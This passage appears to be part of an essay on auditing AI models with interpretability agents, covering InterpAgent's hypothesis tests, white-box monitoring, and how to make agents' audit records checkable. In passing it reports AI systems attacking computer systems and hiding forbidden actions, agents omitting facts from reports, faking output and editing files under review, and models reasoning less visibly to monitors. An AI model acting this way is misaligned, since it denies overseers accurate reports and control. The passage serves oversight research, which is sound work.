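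The agenda's main example is a doctor who questions an AI system's diagnosis. The explanation shows that the system linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because that is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows that the assumption doesn't hold for this patient's group, and can correct it. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps experts catch errors, and count it as a failure if it made them trust a wrong answer.

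This is a better standard than whether people like an explanation, and researchers can measure it by planting errors and counting how many the experts catch. But the agenda is a proposal without results. In the example, the doctor can tell that the assumption is medically wrong, but not whether the system made it. A false explanation could therefore lead the doctor to correct a mistake the system never made and overlook its actual mistake.

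InterpAgent, the system described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, tests its hypotheses against the target model's activations. For each hypothesis about an SAE feature, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them all and scores the hypothesis on seven measures, such as how well it separates the two sets. The agent then proposes revisions based on the weakest scores, while continuing to consider rival hypotheses. If two quite different hypotheses do about equally well, it reports both. This should reduce agents' fixation on early hypotheses. The system also saves every prompt and score so that a person can retrace the steps.

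One feature had the label "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the tests showed that it responded mainly to informal French. A person who doubts the new label can read the prompts and see which ones activated the feature.

The overall results are less convincing than this case. Each original label was compared with up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised label would come first 80% of the time by chance. A revised label ranked above the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the hypotheses, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, so these rates don't show that revision improves labels.

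Tests attached to a hypothesis can also be too weak. A feature that responds to all 12 test prompts that should activate it might still fail on as many as 22% of such prompts in general. The agent that proposes the hypothesis also writes the tests, so its tests may omit cases that would refute the hypothesis. A person can spot the missing cases by reading the saved prompts. A second agent that is given the hypothesis, but not the evidence behind it, could also write the controls.

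### Two demands on the same team

The need for readable accounts is growing just as models' own text may be becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One priority is white-box monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write down less of their thinking, monitors will have to rely more on activations, and people will have less text to compare those activations with.

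Another priority is investigating misbehaviour after it happens. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey sees a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment". Regulators and the public need an explanation in words, even though a monitor can work on raw activations.

A human-readable record of an agent's verdict could be clear and still misrepresent a search that nobody could follow. This is a problem for the compromise of letting the agent search in whatever format works best and requiring a readable record only for the verdict.

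### When a readable record can be trusted

People can check some findings without knowing how the agent reached them. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply them to check the answer. Similarly, suppose an agent analyses raw activations with code and concludes that a model praises only Anthropic researchers. It can supply 50 conversations in which the user works at Anthropic and 50 that are otherwise identical, with the model's answers to each. A person can check the conclusion by reading these and running new ones, without understanding the activations.

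Such a record also has to show how many possible differences the agent tested. If it tests 1,000, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, about 50 will. A report that contains only the most striking of these will look persuasive. InterpAgent corrects for the number of features it searches, then has a language model screen the candidates, which leaves between 0.2% and 4% of them. For an audit, the simplest safeguard is to repeat the chosen test on prompts not used in the search.

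A person checking a claim about what a model intended in one past conversation may have nothing to rerun. They can confirm that an oracle, a probe or an NLA produced the output in the record, but not that the output describes the model correctly.

The shuffling test from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* would help here because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A developer could test the whole audit by running the agent again on shuffled activations, much as an agent can test an oracle by varying the activations. If the verdict changes, the agent was using the activations, although it may still have misread them.

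The compromise is weakest when an agent reports that it found no problem. There is no finding to repeat, so the verdict depends entirely on the quality of the search, and a person can't judge from a list of 10,000 queries which problems those queries would have caught. The best available check is to test the search on problems with known answers, as the investigators did when they hid known times. A developer could run the same search on 20 models with implanted behaviours. If it finds the behaviour in 18 of them, its detection rate on similar problems is probably between 68% and 99%. This works even if nobody can read the search, but the result may not apply to problems unlike the implanted ones.

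An agent's own account of its work is not enough for any of these checks. Claude didn't mention that it knew the circuit it was studying, and the agent that used only 20 examples left this out of its report. The software that runs the tools should automatically record every query and output in a log the agent can't alter. Tampering is a realistic concern, since about 7% of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case contained faked output and MechEvalAgent edited files it was supposed to review. The agent can then write a short summary that cites a log entry for every claim.

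A person will still have time to check only some of the claims. They should first check the ones that would change the decision, then a random sample of the rest. If 5% of an agent's claims are wrong, checking 20 at random gives a 64% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 59 raises that chance to 95%. These odds hold only if the person, rather than the agent, picks the sample.

Developers should also test whether people can understand the record. Singh and colleagues used language models to score how interpretable their statistical models were, but they caution that it is unclear how well such scores reflect what people can understand. A developer could apply Barez's standard directly by planting errors in some of an agent's records and counting how many the human reviewers find.
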